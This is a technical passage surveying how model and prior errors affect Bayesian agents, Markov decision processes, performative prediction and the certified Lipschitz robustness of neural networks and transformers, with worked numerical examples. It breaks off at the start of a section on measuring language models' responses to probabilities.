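An obvious objection is that nobody would choose these models, since they depend on the data and make the actual observation almost impossible. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in a Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. They also test what happens if the models can't make the data too improbable. In their example, the agent estimates the probability that a quantity exceeds 0.75, and the highest prior estimate is 0.5. Each candidate distribution must give the data a probability within a factor of k of a reference value. The highest posterior estimate, at very fine resolution, is

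1 / (1 + 1/k²).

This is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.8 when k is 2, and 0.99 when k is 10. With k = 1, every candidate predicts the data equally well, so the agent's conclusions are perfectly stable but it can't learn anything. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

If the limit applies to each data point separately, the errors compound. With an allowed error of a factor of 1.1 in either direction, 25 data points can multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. In the sensor example, that could raise the probability of a fault from 0.01 to 0.54 even if the readings carry no information. All 25 errors would have to favour the same conclusion, which a systematic flaw in the model could cause.

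Sprungk argues that brittleness doesn't contradict the Lipschitz bounds, because the two results measure perturbations differently. Owhadi and colleagues compare the whole distribution of possible data for each parameter value. Two models can be close by this standard and still give completely different probabilities to the data the agent observed. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and averages the error in the log-likelihood over the prior. Stability also returns if we limit the prior-averaged error in the likelihood at every possible observation. When a prior is only partly specified, the set of all priors that share the specified features is usually very different from a small ball around one of them.

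Both results are correct, and which one is useful depends on which distance an analyst can justify. Checking a model against overall frequencies may show that it is close in total variation, but that isn't enough to trust the posterior after one very specific observation. Using Sprungk's distance requires knowing how accurate the likelihood is at that observation, which may never have occurred before.

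Brittleness is less of a threat when the data can take only a few values. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads, while the others land heads 49% of the time. An agent believes that there are 100 coins and that the others are fair. Someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in a row. The agent gives a probability of 0.912 that this is the coin that always lands heads, and the correct figure is 0.925.

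Even when an observation has few possible values, the perturbation must be small compared with the probability of the evidence to keep the posterior stable. In the earlier example, a change of 0.01 in total variation can remove every false alarm, so a fault becomes certain when the alarm sounds. Recording data more coarsely makes each observation more probable. If the agent with the sensor recorded only whether a reading was above or below 0.7, a change of one millionth in the model would hardly affect its posterior. Owhadi and colleagues similarly suggest that coarse models may be safer than very detailed ones when information is limited.

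### Errors that more data cannot cure

*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) distinguishes two errors that can remain after an agent has updated. The posterior may give the wrong weight to each value of a parameter, or the likelihood may give the wrong distribution of outcomes for each value. If errors are limited to a small KL divergence r, the worst error in the posterior raises the expected cost by about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values. The worst error in the likelihood raises it by about √(2r) times the average standard deviation of the cost when the parameter is known. The paper calls the quantities multiplying √(2r) posterior sensitivity and likelihood sensitivity, respectively.

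Suppose an agent estimates the fault rate of a fleet at 0.04 from past tasks, and r is 0.0001. After 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.006, and the worst error in the posterior lowers the expected utility of proceeding by about 0.009. After 100,000 tasks, that loss falls to 0.0009. But the result of the next task is either 10 or −90, with a standard deviation of about 20, so the worst error in the likelihood lowers expected utility by about 0.28 in both cases. Such an error could arise if the next task differs from the past ones, so that even a perfectly known past rate doesn't apply to it.

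Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a seller who doesn't know exactly how demand depends on price. The seller's best estimates imply a price of $5 and an expected revenue of $12.50. Learning more about the demand curve reduces posterior sensitivity, eventually to zero, but leaves likelihood sensitivity at that price unchanged, because demand still varies randomly around the curve. Both sensitivities rise with the price, so a cautious seller charges less. When the seller is very uncertain about the curve, charging less greatly reduces posterior sensitivity and only slightly reduces expected revenue.

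Posterior sensitivity vanishes with more data while Sprungk's constant can grow, because Gotoh and colleagues perturb the posterior after the agent has learned, whereas Sprungk perturbs the prior beforehand. Once a posterior has collapsed to a single value, every other distribution has infinite KL divergence from it, so no perturbation of finite KL divergence can change it, even if the agent has settled on the wrong value.

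If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may become very confident in a wrong answer. Under regularity conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the parameter value that fits the data best on average, even if no value fits well. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) identifies the model as the main influence on how outliers affect a posterior. Analysts can look for such problems by varying the settings of the prior and the model, and *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (2026) proposes a practical way to measure the effect. But this check covers only the alternatives that analysts think to include.

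Owhadi and colleagues show how large the remaining error can be. An agent that models its data as normally distributed will learn the correct mean and standard deviation even if the data aren't normal. It will then assign a probability of about two in a billion to a value at least six standard deviations from the mean. The true probability could be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times larger. They admit that this comparison is "almost perversely extreme", since a moderate sample would show that such data aren't normal. But a distribution can look normal in the middle and have much fatter tails, and a reasonable amount of data may not reveal the difference.

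## Allowing for repeated decisions and feedback

The bounds so far cover a single decision. An agent that looks after a machine for years makes thousands, and each one affects the context of the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some context, called a state, takes an action and earns a reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy here gives an action for each state, and its value is the expected total of its future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by g^t. The discount factor, g, lies between 0 and 1. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 100 when g = 0.99.

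### How errors build up

Suppose the agent's probabilities for the next state are off by at most e in total variation, whatever the current state. Let V be the true value of a fixed policy, V′ the value the agent calculates, and D the largest difference between them in any state.

1. Both calculations include the same reward now. They differ only in the future part, which is g times the average of V under the true probabilities or g times the average of V′ under the agent's.
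2. Replacing the true probabilities with the agent's changes the average of V by at most e/(1 − g), because V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g).
3. Replacing V with V′ changes the average by at most D.
4. So D ≤ g × e/(1 − g) + g × D, which gives D ≤ g × e/(1 − g)².

This result is called the simulation lemma. With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum value. With e = 0.01 it is 99, which is almost the maximum value, so the bound is barely informative. The formula contains a square because about 1/(1 − g) future steps matter, and an error at any of them can affect all the rewards that follow.

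The bound is looser than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it allows the agent to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so that after 100 steps it would have misplaced everything. In fact, the true and assumed distributions after t steps still share at least (1 − e)^t of their probability, which is 37% after 100 steps. Adding up the unshared part over all steps gives

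D ≤ 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)).

The bound is 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and the agent believes it will never break. If the machine actually has a 1% chance of breaking for good at each step, the agent expects 100 but the true value is 50.3, so the error equals the bound of 49.7.

An agent that chooses a policy using the wrong probabilities may overrate the policy it picks by up to D and underrate the best one by up to D. Its regret is therefore at most 2D, or about 18 when e = 0.001.

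These bounds depend only on the size of an error, though some errors of the same size do far more harm than others. Ignoring a 0.1% chance of a breakdown would change the value by 0.1 instead of 9 if the breakdown stopped the machine for only one step. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, show how to calculate how much a particular error matters in problems with a fixed number of steps. They mix a small share of some new event into the transition probabilities and take the derivative of the best attainable value with respect to that share. Their motivation came from transport planning, where models often leave out unlikely events for lack of data. The derivative shows which of those events are worth measuring.

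### When similar states have similar values

If the value changes gradually from one state to the next, we can use Wasserstein distance and don't need a limit on the rewards. Suppose the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of change in the state or action, and the distribution of the next state changes by at most L_p, in Wasserstein distance. Take two starting states a distance d apart, and let the agent follow the same actions from both. The rewards differ by at most L_r × d now, L_r × L_p × d at the next step, and so on. With discounting, the total difference is at most

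d × L_r × (1 + gL_p + (gL_p)² + …) = d × L_r / (1 − gL_p),

provided that gL_p is less than 1. *Lipschitz MDPs* proves that the best attainable value has this Lipschitz constant. For a given policy with Lipschitz constant L_π, a difference in the state also leads to a difference in the action, so the condition becomes

g × (1 + L_π) × L_p < 1.

A policy that switches abruptly at a threshold has no finite L_π, so it can't meet this condition, though the best attainable value may still be Lipschitz.

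The notes illustrate the result with a shop that orders stock. One more unit in stock today means one more tomorrow, so L_p = 1. Each unit costs 1 to buy and 2 to hold, and each unit of unmet demand costs 5. With g = 0.9, the Lipschitz constant of the lowest attainable cost is at most (1 + 5)/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Suppose the shop's demand forecast is off by 0.01 units. Repeating the four steps above with Wasserstein distance shows that the lowest attainable cost changes by at most 0.9 × 60 × 0.01/0.1 = 5.4 through future stock, plus 0.5 through the direct effect of demand on each step's costs.

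The condition for a given policy can be too strict. Suppose the shop always orders enough to bring its stock up to a fixed level. Its orders fall by one for each extra unit in stock, so L_π = 1 and the left side of the condition is 1.8. But these orders cancel out differences in stock, while the formula treats them as adding to those differences. When the condition fails, the notes recommend checking directly whether the value is Lipschitz.

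Sometimes the value isn't Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) gives an example in which the state is a number x between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step until it reaches 1. The reward is zero up to x = 1/2 and rises gradually above that. With g = 0.707, gL_p is 1.41, and the rewards make the value of starting at x equal to √x, which is infinitely steep at 0. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and earns nothing, but one that starts at 0.0001 reaches 1 after 14 steps. The problem is worse for patient agents. In the version with g = 0.99, starting at one millionth is worth 82% as much as starting at 1.

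### Planning for the worst case

Wasserstein robustness removes this steepness from the planner's calculations by having the planner assume the worst distribution of the next state within a Wasserstein distance δ of the expected one. Wang and Blanchet prove that the best worst-case value is then Lipschitz for every δ above zero, even if gL_p is greater than 1, as long as expected rewards don't grow too fast.

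Their proof compares two states a distance d apart. The expected distributions of the next state are at most L_p × d apart, so every distribution within δ of one is within δ + L_p × d of the other. Widening the radius from δ to δ + L_p × d lowers the worst-case value by at most a multiple of L_p × d/δ. The Lipschitz constant therefore grows in proportion to 1/δ as δ shrinks. In the doubling example with g = 0.707, it is at most about 201 when δ = 0.01.

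With that δ, the planner assigns a value of 0 to any start below 0.005, because in the worst case the first step returns the state to 0. The example has only one action, so the agent's actual return is still √x, and only the planner's estimate becomes smoother. A limit on KL divergence wouldn't smooth even the estimate, because the next state is certain and any other distribution has infinite KL divergence from it.

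In continuous time, *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) derives a Lipschitz constant for robust values under a version of the original condition, namely that the discount rate ρ exceeds L_F, a bound on how fast nearby states can move apart. The constant is L_c/(ρ − L_F), where L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the cost.

### A wrong belief about the starting state

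An agent that can't observe the state directly needs a prior over where it starts. In *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2019) study an agent that plans with a wrong prior but knows how the system and its sensors work. If the prior is off by e in total variation, their bound on regret is 4e/(1 − g) times the largest possible cost of one step. With g = 0.99, costs of at most 1 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.4, compared with 18 for the same error in the transition probabilities. The error in the prior does less harm because it enters only once. Given the true starting state, both models give the same probabilities for everything that follows.

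A prior that is close in Wasserstein distance gives no such guarantee. Suppose an agent must estimate a quantity that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and its loss is the square of its error. Its sensor reports only whether the quantity is at least 0.5. The agent believes that the lower value is slightly below 0.5, so it expects the sensor to distinguish the two values. In fact the sensor always reports "at least 0.5", so the agent always estimates 1. Its average loss is 1/8, whereas always estimating 0.75 would give an average loss of 1/16. This gap stays the same however close the agent's assumed lower value is to 0.5.

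Kara and Yüksel prove that regret does vanish as the prior improves in this weaker sense if the sensor is noisy enough that a small change in the state only slightly changes the distribution of readings, in total variation. Normally distributed noise has this effect. They also assume bounded, continuous costs, a compact set of actions, and transition probabilities that change continuously. Their result matters for agents that learn their prior from samples of a continuous quantity. However large such a sample is, its total variation distance from the distribution it came from is 1, so the 4e/(1 − g) bound is useless unless the agent smooths the sample into a density.

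Without discounting, even these conditions aren't enough. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a hidden state doubles at every step, and each step costs 1 once the state has passed 1. Starting at 0 costs nothing, but starting at any positive number gives a long-run average cost of 1. But if the agent's beliefs settle into the same long-run pattern from every starting point, the prior has no effect on the average cost.

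### Decisions that change the probabilities

In a Markov decision process, the agent plans for the effects of its actions. Many systems instead fit a decision to recent data, act on it, and fit again when the data change, even if their own decisions caused the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges more interest as a result, and thereby makes default more likely.

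Let D(θ) be the context distribution that follows from decision θ. Its sensitivity is the smallest ε for which

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × |θ − θ′|

for every pair of decisions. Suppose that the loss is strongly convex in the decision with constant μ (the mirror image of strong concavity), and that its slope with respect to the decision changes by at most β per unit of change in the context. This second property is a form of smoothness. To see whether repeated re-optimisation settles, compare what happens after two decisions, θ and θ′.

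1. The distributions that follow are at most ε|θ − θ′| apart.
2. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, the slopes of expected loss under these distributions differ by at most βε|θ − θ′| at any given decision.
3. As with actions on a sliding scale, dividing by μ bounds the distance between the new best decisions, which are therefore at most (εβ/μ)|θ − θ′| apart.

If ε < μ/β, every round shrinks the distance between the two by at least a fixed factor. Re-optimisation then converges to the same decision from any starting point. This decision is stable, meaning it is the best response to the distribution it produces.

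For example, suppose an agent reserves θ hours for each repair and its loss is the square of its error, so μ and β are both 2 and ε must be below 1. Repairs take longer when more time is reserved for them. Each takes 2 + aθ hours, so the sensitivity is a. With a = 0.5, an agent that starts by reserving 2 hours moves to 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching the stable decision of 4 hours. With a = 1.5, it moves to 5, 9.5, 16.25 and keeps increasing without limit. With a = 1, it adds two hours every time, and no stable decision exists. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a similar linear example in which the stable point disappears when ε is exactly μ/β.

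### Choices that never settle

The loss of the agent with two actions is not strongly convex. Suppose the agent announces a probability q of proceeding without a check, and the people who maintain the systems become more careless as q rises, so that faults occur at a rate of 0.01 + 0.09q. If the agent always checks, the fault rate is 0.01, which makes proceeding better, so the agent switches to q = 1. The fault rate then rises to 0.10, and the agent goes back to always checking. It repeats this cycle forever, even though the fault rate responds gradually to q.

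Softmax can stop the cycle. It is equivalent to subtracting a penalty with μ = 4T from expected utility, and β is 100 because the advantage of proceeding over checking changes by 100 per unit of p. The condition is therefore 0.09 < 4T/100, or T > 2.25. At T = 4.5, q moves from 0 to 71%, 37%, 54% and 45%, and settles at 48%. At T = 1, it ends up alternating between about 1% and 98%.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a real case in which the distribution itself changes abruptly. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. The paper also cites a proof that finding a single stable decision is PPAD-hard when εβ/μ is greater than 1, which is strong evidence that no efficient method works in general.

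Their result avoids both problems by choosing at random among several models. It requires a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the learner records every model such an algorithm produces and picks one uniformly at random, the mixture is approximately stable, however the distribution responds. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Complete retraining alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. A learner that takes small steps instead stays near 1/2. Its data are then about half zeros and half ones, for which 1/2 is the best single prediction.

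A neural network's loss is also not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge under a different assumption about how the distribution responds to the model. Feedback also occurs when language models are trained on generated text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that repeating this process can degrade a model or remove some outputs from its distribution.

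### Stable decisions and good decisions

In the example with careless maintenance, q = 4/9 is stable without softmax. The fault rate is then 0.05, so the two actions tie and the agent has no reason to change. It earns 5, the same as if it always checked. With q = 2/9, the fault rate would be 0.03 and the agent would earn 5.44, the most it can get. But at that fault rate proceeding appears to earn 2 more than checking, so an agent that re-optimises on its latest data would abandon the best policy. To find and keep that policy, the agent has to account for how people would respond to other values of q.

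The best decision can also be a forecast that misstates the probability. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction influences the outcome of a biased coin. With a bias of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.25, the stable forecast gives the likelier side a probability of 77%, which matches the true probability, and has an average squared error of 0.179. A forecast of 90% lowers the error to 0.170, because it raises the true probability to 80% and so makes the outcome more predictable. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the forecast is for.

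Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal decisions are close together if the loss is strongly convex and both the loss and the distribution are Lipschitz. The constraints on an agent's decisions can also shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study cases such as parking prices, where drivers' responses affect both revenue and the constraints. Their condition requires the sum of εβ/μ and a second term, for the shift in the constraints, to be below 1.

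*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) presents a method that allows for this feedback and also protects against sampling error. At each round, the method finds a worst-case version of the latest data and fits the next decision to it. If a contraction factor is below 1, the decisions converge to a stable point, or to a neighbourhood of a stable point if the method finds the worst case only approximately. When the distribution doesn't respond to decisions, this factor is zero in ordinary retraining but can be positive here, because the method calculates the worst case for the previous decision. Protecting against sampling error can therefore make convergence harder to guarantee.

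They tested the method on a credit-scoring dataset with simulated applicants who changed three of their features to get a better score. Repeated re-optimisation converged within 20 rounds at every sensitivity they tried, with larger swings when applicants responded more strongly. The robust method was more accurate than ordinary training after deployment when applicants responded, but less accurate when they didn't. The experiment assumes a formula for how applicants respond, so a lender can't use it to determine whether its real customers are insensitive enough for the guarantee to apply.

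## Finding a Lipschitz constant for a trained network

The bounds so far assume that we can write down the agent's utilities and decision function. But many agents are neural networks, whose decision functions are made up of millions or billions of trained numbers. A network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a set of sensor readings, and calculates a score for each possible action or label, and the agent picks the one with the highest score. This choice still jumps from one option to another, as it must for any finite list of actions, so Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier Lipschitz if its scores are Lipschitz.

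### The margin certificate

We can use a Lipschitz constant for the scores to find a distance that an input can move without changing the top label. If the constant is L, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores, then moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most Ld.

1. The list of scores moves by at most L × d.
2. For a given movement of the list, the lead shrinks fastest if the top score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount, s. The list then moves by √2 × s and the lead shrinks by 2s, which is √2 times as much.
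3. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × d.

The top label stays the same as long as

d < lead / (√2 × L).

With a lead of 1, the certified radius is 0.71 if L is 1 and 0.00071 if L is 1,000. In an ordinary digital image, each colour value runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The second radius is smaller than one step, so it covers only the original image.

A large lead means little without the constant L, because multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both by 1,000. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small photograph. An ordinary network has a lead of 10.2 but loses all of it when the image changes by about 0.07 in the worst direction they plot, so its constant must be at least about 100. The other network has a constant of 1 and a certified radius of 0.24.

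### Multiplying the constants of the layers

A simple network applies a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. If one layer stretches differences by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Multiplying all the layers' constants therefore gives an upper bound on the network's constant.

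This bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together they return any pair of positive numbers unchanged, and the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is the one the next layer also stretches most. The overestimate compounds with depth, and fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 640 million.

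Many networks also add each layer's input to its output. If a layer has a Lipschitz constant of L without this addition, its constant can be as high as 1 + L with it, so the bound can double at every layer even when L is 1.

Finding the exact constant is NP-hard in general, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains. Some of the methods it covers prove tighter bounds, for example by using convex optimisation to account for what the layers can do jointly. Others only estimate the constant. One divides the product of the layers' constants by about π for each junction between layers, or by nearly 30,000 in total for ten layers. This correction assumes a very wide network in which the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers are random and independent. In trained networks they are not independent, so the correction does not give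 a proven bound. Another method measures how steeply the scores change at points sampled near an input, which may miss the steepest point.

An estimate of L that is too low is dangerous because the certified radius is calculated by dividing by L, so the radius comes out too large. Brau and colleagues warn that the standard method for finding a largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. They also describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of test images, although attacks within the stated radius succeeded.

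### Networks with a constant of 1

Designers can avoid the loose product by controlling the constant from the start. An orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, as a rotation does, so a network of orthogonal matrices and functions with a constant of 1 has a constant of at most 1. One way to train such a network is to penalise matrices that are not orthogonal, which makes them only approximately orthogonal. Another is to calculate each matrix with a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1. A third is to restrict the training algorithm to steps from one orthogonal matrix to another. Aiming for 1 rather than another constant loses little, because, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes, any function with a finite constant is a rescaled version of one with a constant of 1.

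The network must still learn to produce large leads, so designers use loss functions that penalise any lead too small for the radius they want. After training, computing a certificate takes only one run of the network, but the constraint and the larger leads reduce accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters. The table gives their best results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories. "Certified" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose certificate covers the stated radius.

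| Images | Radius | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A distance of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two-thirds of a step each. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and the network for the larger radius labelled far fewer unaltered images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network also needed extra training images from a generative model. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

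A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a faulty machine for a sound one, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for all similar readings. Testers know the right labels, so they can leave such cases out of the certified share, but someone using the network can't tell a certified mistake from a certified correct answer.

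### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for any network, even one whose constant is unknown. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. The answer then stays the same within a radius of

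(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normal variable has an 84% chance of falling below the point one standard deviation above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Brau and colleagues explain the formula as another Lipschitz bound. With noise added, Φ⁻¹ of each answer's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any network.

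In the running example, suppose the agent believes the probability of a fault is 0.04 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. It proceeds if the noisy value is below 0.05 and otherwise checks, so it proceeds 84% of the time. The formula gives a radius of 0.005 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.01, which is exactly the distance from 0.04 to the threshold of 0.05.

For a real network, we can only estimate p₁ and p₂ by sampling, and certifying a large radius takes many samples. Suppose every noisy copy gets the same answer and we accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. We can then certify a radius of about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by only about half. According to *RRISE* (2026), researchers have used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, which takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. Hu and colleagues argue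 that even a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate is too high for security-critical uses.

Newer methods need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and is nearly ten times as fast. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the results of the vote.

Accuracy is harder to fix. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing performs poorly if the original model does badly on perturbed inputs. Smoothing also requires running a language model several times for every prompt.

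### Why attention has no global constant

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Their main component, attention, replaces each token's numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, so a change in the input alters both the numbers being averaged and their weights.

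A small example shows why this prevents a global Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are three tokens, each represented by a single number: e, r and −r. To update the first token, attention gives the three numbers weights proportional to exp(e²), exp(er) and exp(−er). When e = 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. Increasing e slightly moves weight from −r to r, so the average rises at a rate of

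(1 + 2r²) / 3.

This is 1 when r = 1, 67 when r = 10 and 6,667 when r = 100. No constant is large enough for every r.

If the inputs have a maximum size, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that this is always true in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But the available bounds on it can be very large. One that Luo and colleagues review grows roughly with the square of the inputs' size and the square root of the number of tokens.

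Researchers have also redesigned attention. The transformer in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* has a constant of 1 when only the token being updated changes, and a finite constant for changes to the other tokens. For existing models, *BlockCert* (2025) has to assume a Lipschitz property, because its method can't prove that every block has a constant of 1 in a useful norm. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

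### A transformer with a proved bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance a transformer loses when its Lipschitz constant has to stay small. They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. To make a bound possible, they divided attention's dot products by a larger number than usual and removed the normalisation layers, which can be arbitrarily steep. They also capped how much each matrix could stretch its input. The table shows some of their results.

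| Cap on each matrix | Proved bound on the constant | Training tokens | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Newhouse and colleagues matched the standard model only by letting the bound rise to 10^264 and using four times as much training text. Even the model that came within 3 percentage points of it had a bound of 10^110. A bound of 10^264 certifies only changes of around 10^−264. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10^−45, so the certificate covers only an identical input.

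These figures are upper bounds, so the models' actual sensitivity may be far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. This is plausible, but a batch of ordinary text can't rule out an input that produces much larger changes.

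A small bound can still guarantee little about individual predictions. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root-mean-square size. The model scores about 50,000 tokens, so a large change in two scores hardly affects the root mean square. With a bound of 10 and a lead of 1, the reasoning behind the margin certificate guarantees the top prediction only for input changes below about 0.0003. Replacing one token with another can change the input by 1 or more. The guarantee therefore covers small numerical disturbances, such as rounding errors, but not the replacement of a word.

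The distance between tokens may also have little to do with the change we care about. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that count edits instead, but these have the same problem. The two delete commands, for example, differ by one character.

### From changed inputs to changed distributions

The certificates so far cover a change to one input. To cover a shift in the distribution of inputs, we can bound the network's risk, which is its expected loss. Suppose the loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of change in the scores, and the scores change by at most L_f per unit of change in the input. For a fixed label, the loss is then a Lipschitz function of the input with constant L_ℓ × L_f. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a shift of size ρ in 1-Wasserstein distance should raise the risk by at most

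ρ × L_ℓ × L_f.

If ρ is 0.01 and L_ℓ is 1, the bound is 0.01 for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and 10 for a network with a constant of 1,000. A bound of 10 is useless if the loss never exceeds 1.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states this bound as a theorem with three assumptions. The loss must be Lipschitz in the network's output, and the network must have a known Lipschitz bound. The distribution of inputs may shift by at most ρ, but the probability of each label given the input must stay the same, a condition known as covariate shift.

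These assumptions are not enough. Suppose a machine is faulty exactly when its gauge reads above 0.5, and a network predicts "no fault" whatever the gauge reads. Its Lipschitz constant is zero. The network is always right if every gauge reads 0.499 and always wrong if every gauge reads 0.501. These two distributions are only 0.002 apart and the relation between reading and fault is the same in both, yet the risk rises from 0 to 1. The theorem implies that it can't rise at all. The error is in a lemma that compares the losses at two inputs but uses the label probabilities of only one of them.

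The bound holds if each label stays with its input as the input moves. For example, the gauges might drift by 0.002 while the machines and their faults stay the same. This drift slightly changes the relation between reading and fault, so it is not covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the bound needs another term. Adding ρ × K is enough if the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the label probabilities change by at most K in total variation per unit of input. In the gauge example, the label changes abruptly at 0.5, so there is no finite K.

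An earlier method, from Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, already required labels to stay with their inputs. It bounds accuracy without a Lipschitz constant for the network by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. The argument has two steps:

1. If two inputs are close, the distributions of their noisy versions overlap heavily. The chance of a correct answer can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions, which we can write as ψ(d) for inputs a distance d apart.
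2. A shift of size ε moves inputs by an average of ε under the best transport plan. Because ψ rises ever more slowly as d grows, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ(ε), and so is the change in accuracy.

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is erf(ε / (2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and a shift of 0.5 by at most 38. The guarantee is about average accuracy, so the network needs only one noisy copy of each input when in use. Certifying a whole distribution takes about as many samples as certifying a single input with ordinary smoothing.

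Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by the settings of a transformation, such as a change in colour balance or brightness. A slight change can alter every pixel, so it may be large in Euclidean distance but small in these settings. The resulting guarantee covers only the transformations the analyst has chosen. It also starts from the network's accuracy on noisy inputs, which may already be lower than its accuracy on the originals.

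## Measuring how language models respond to probabilities and to signs of a test

When no proof gives a useful Lipschitz constant, we can still measure how an agent responds to changes in probability. We give it many decisions with different probabilities, record its choices and fit a curve. The curve estimates how the agent responds under the conditions we tested, but doesn't guarantee how it will respond under others.

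### Fitting a decision function

Suppose we can run the agent from the running example as often as we like.

1. Tell it the probability of a fault, p, and vary p from 0.005 to 0.2.
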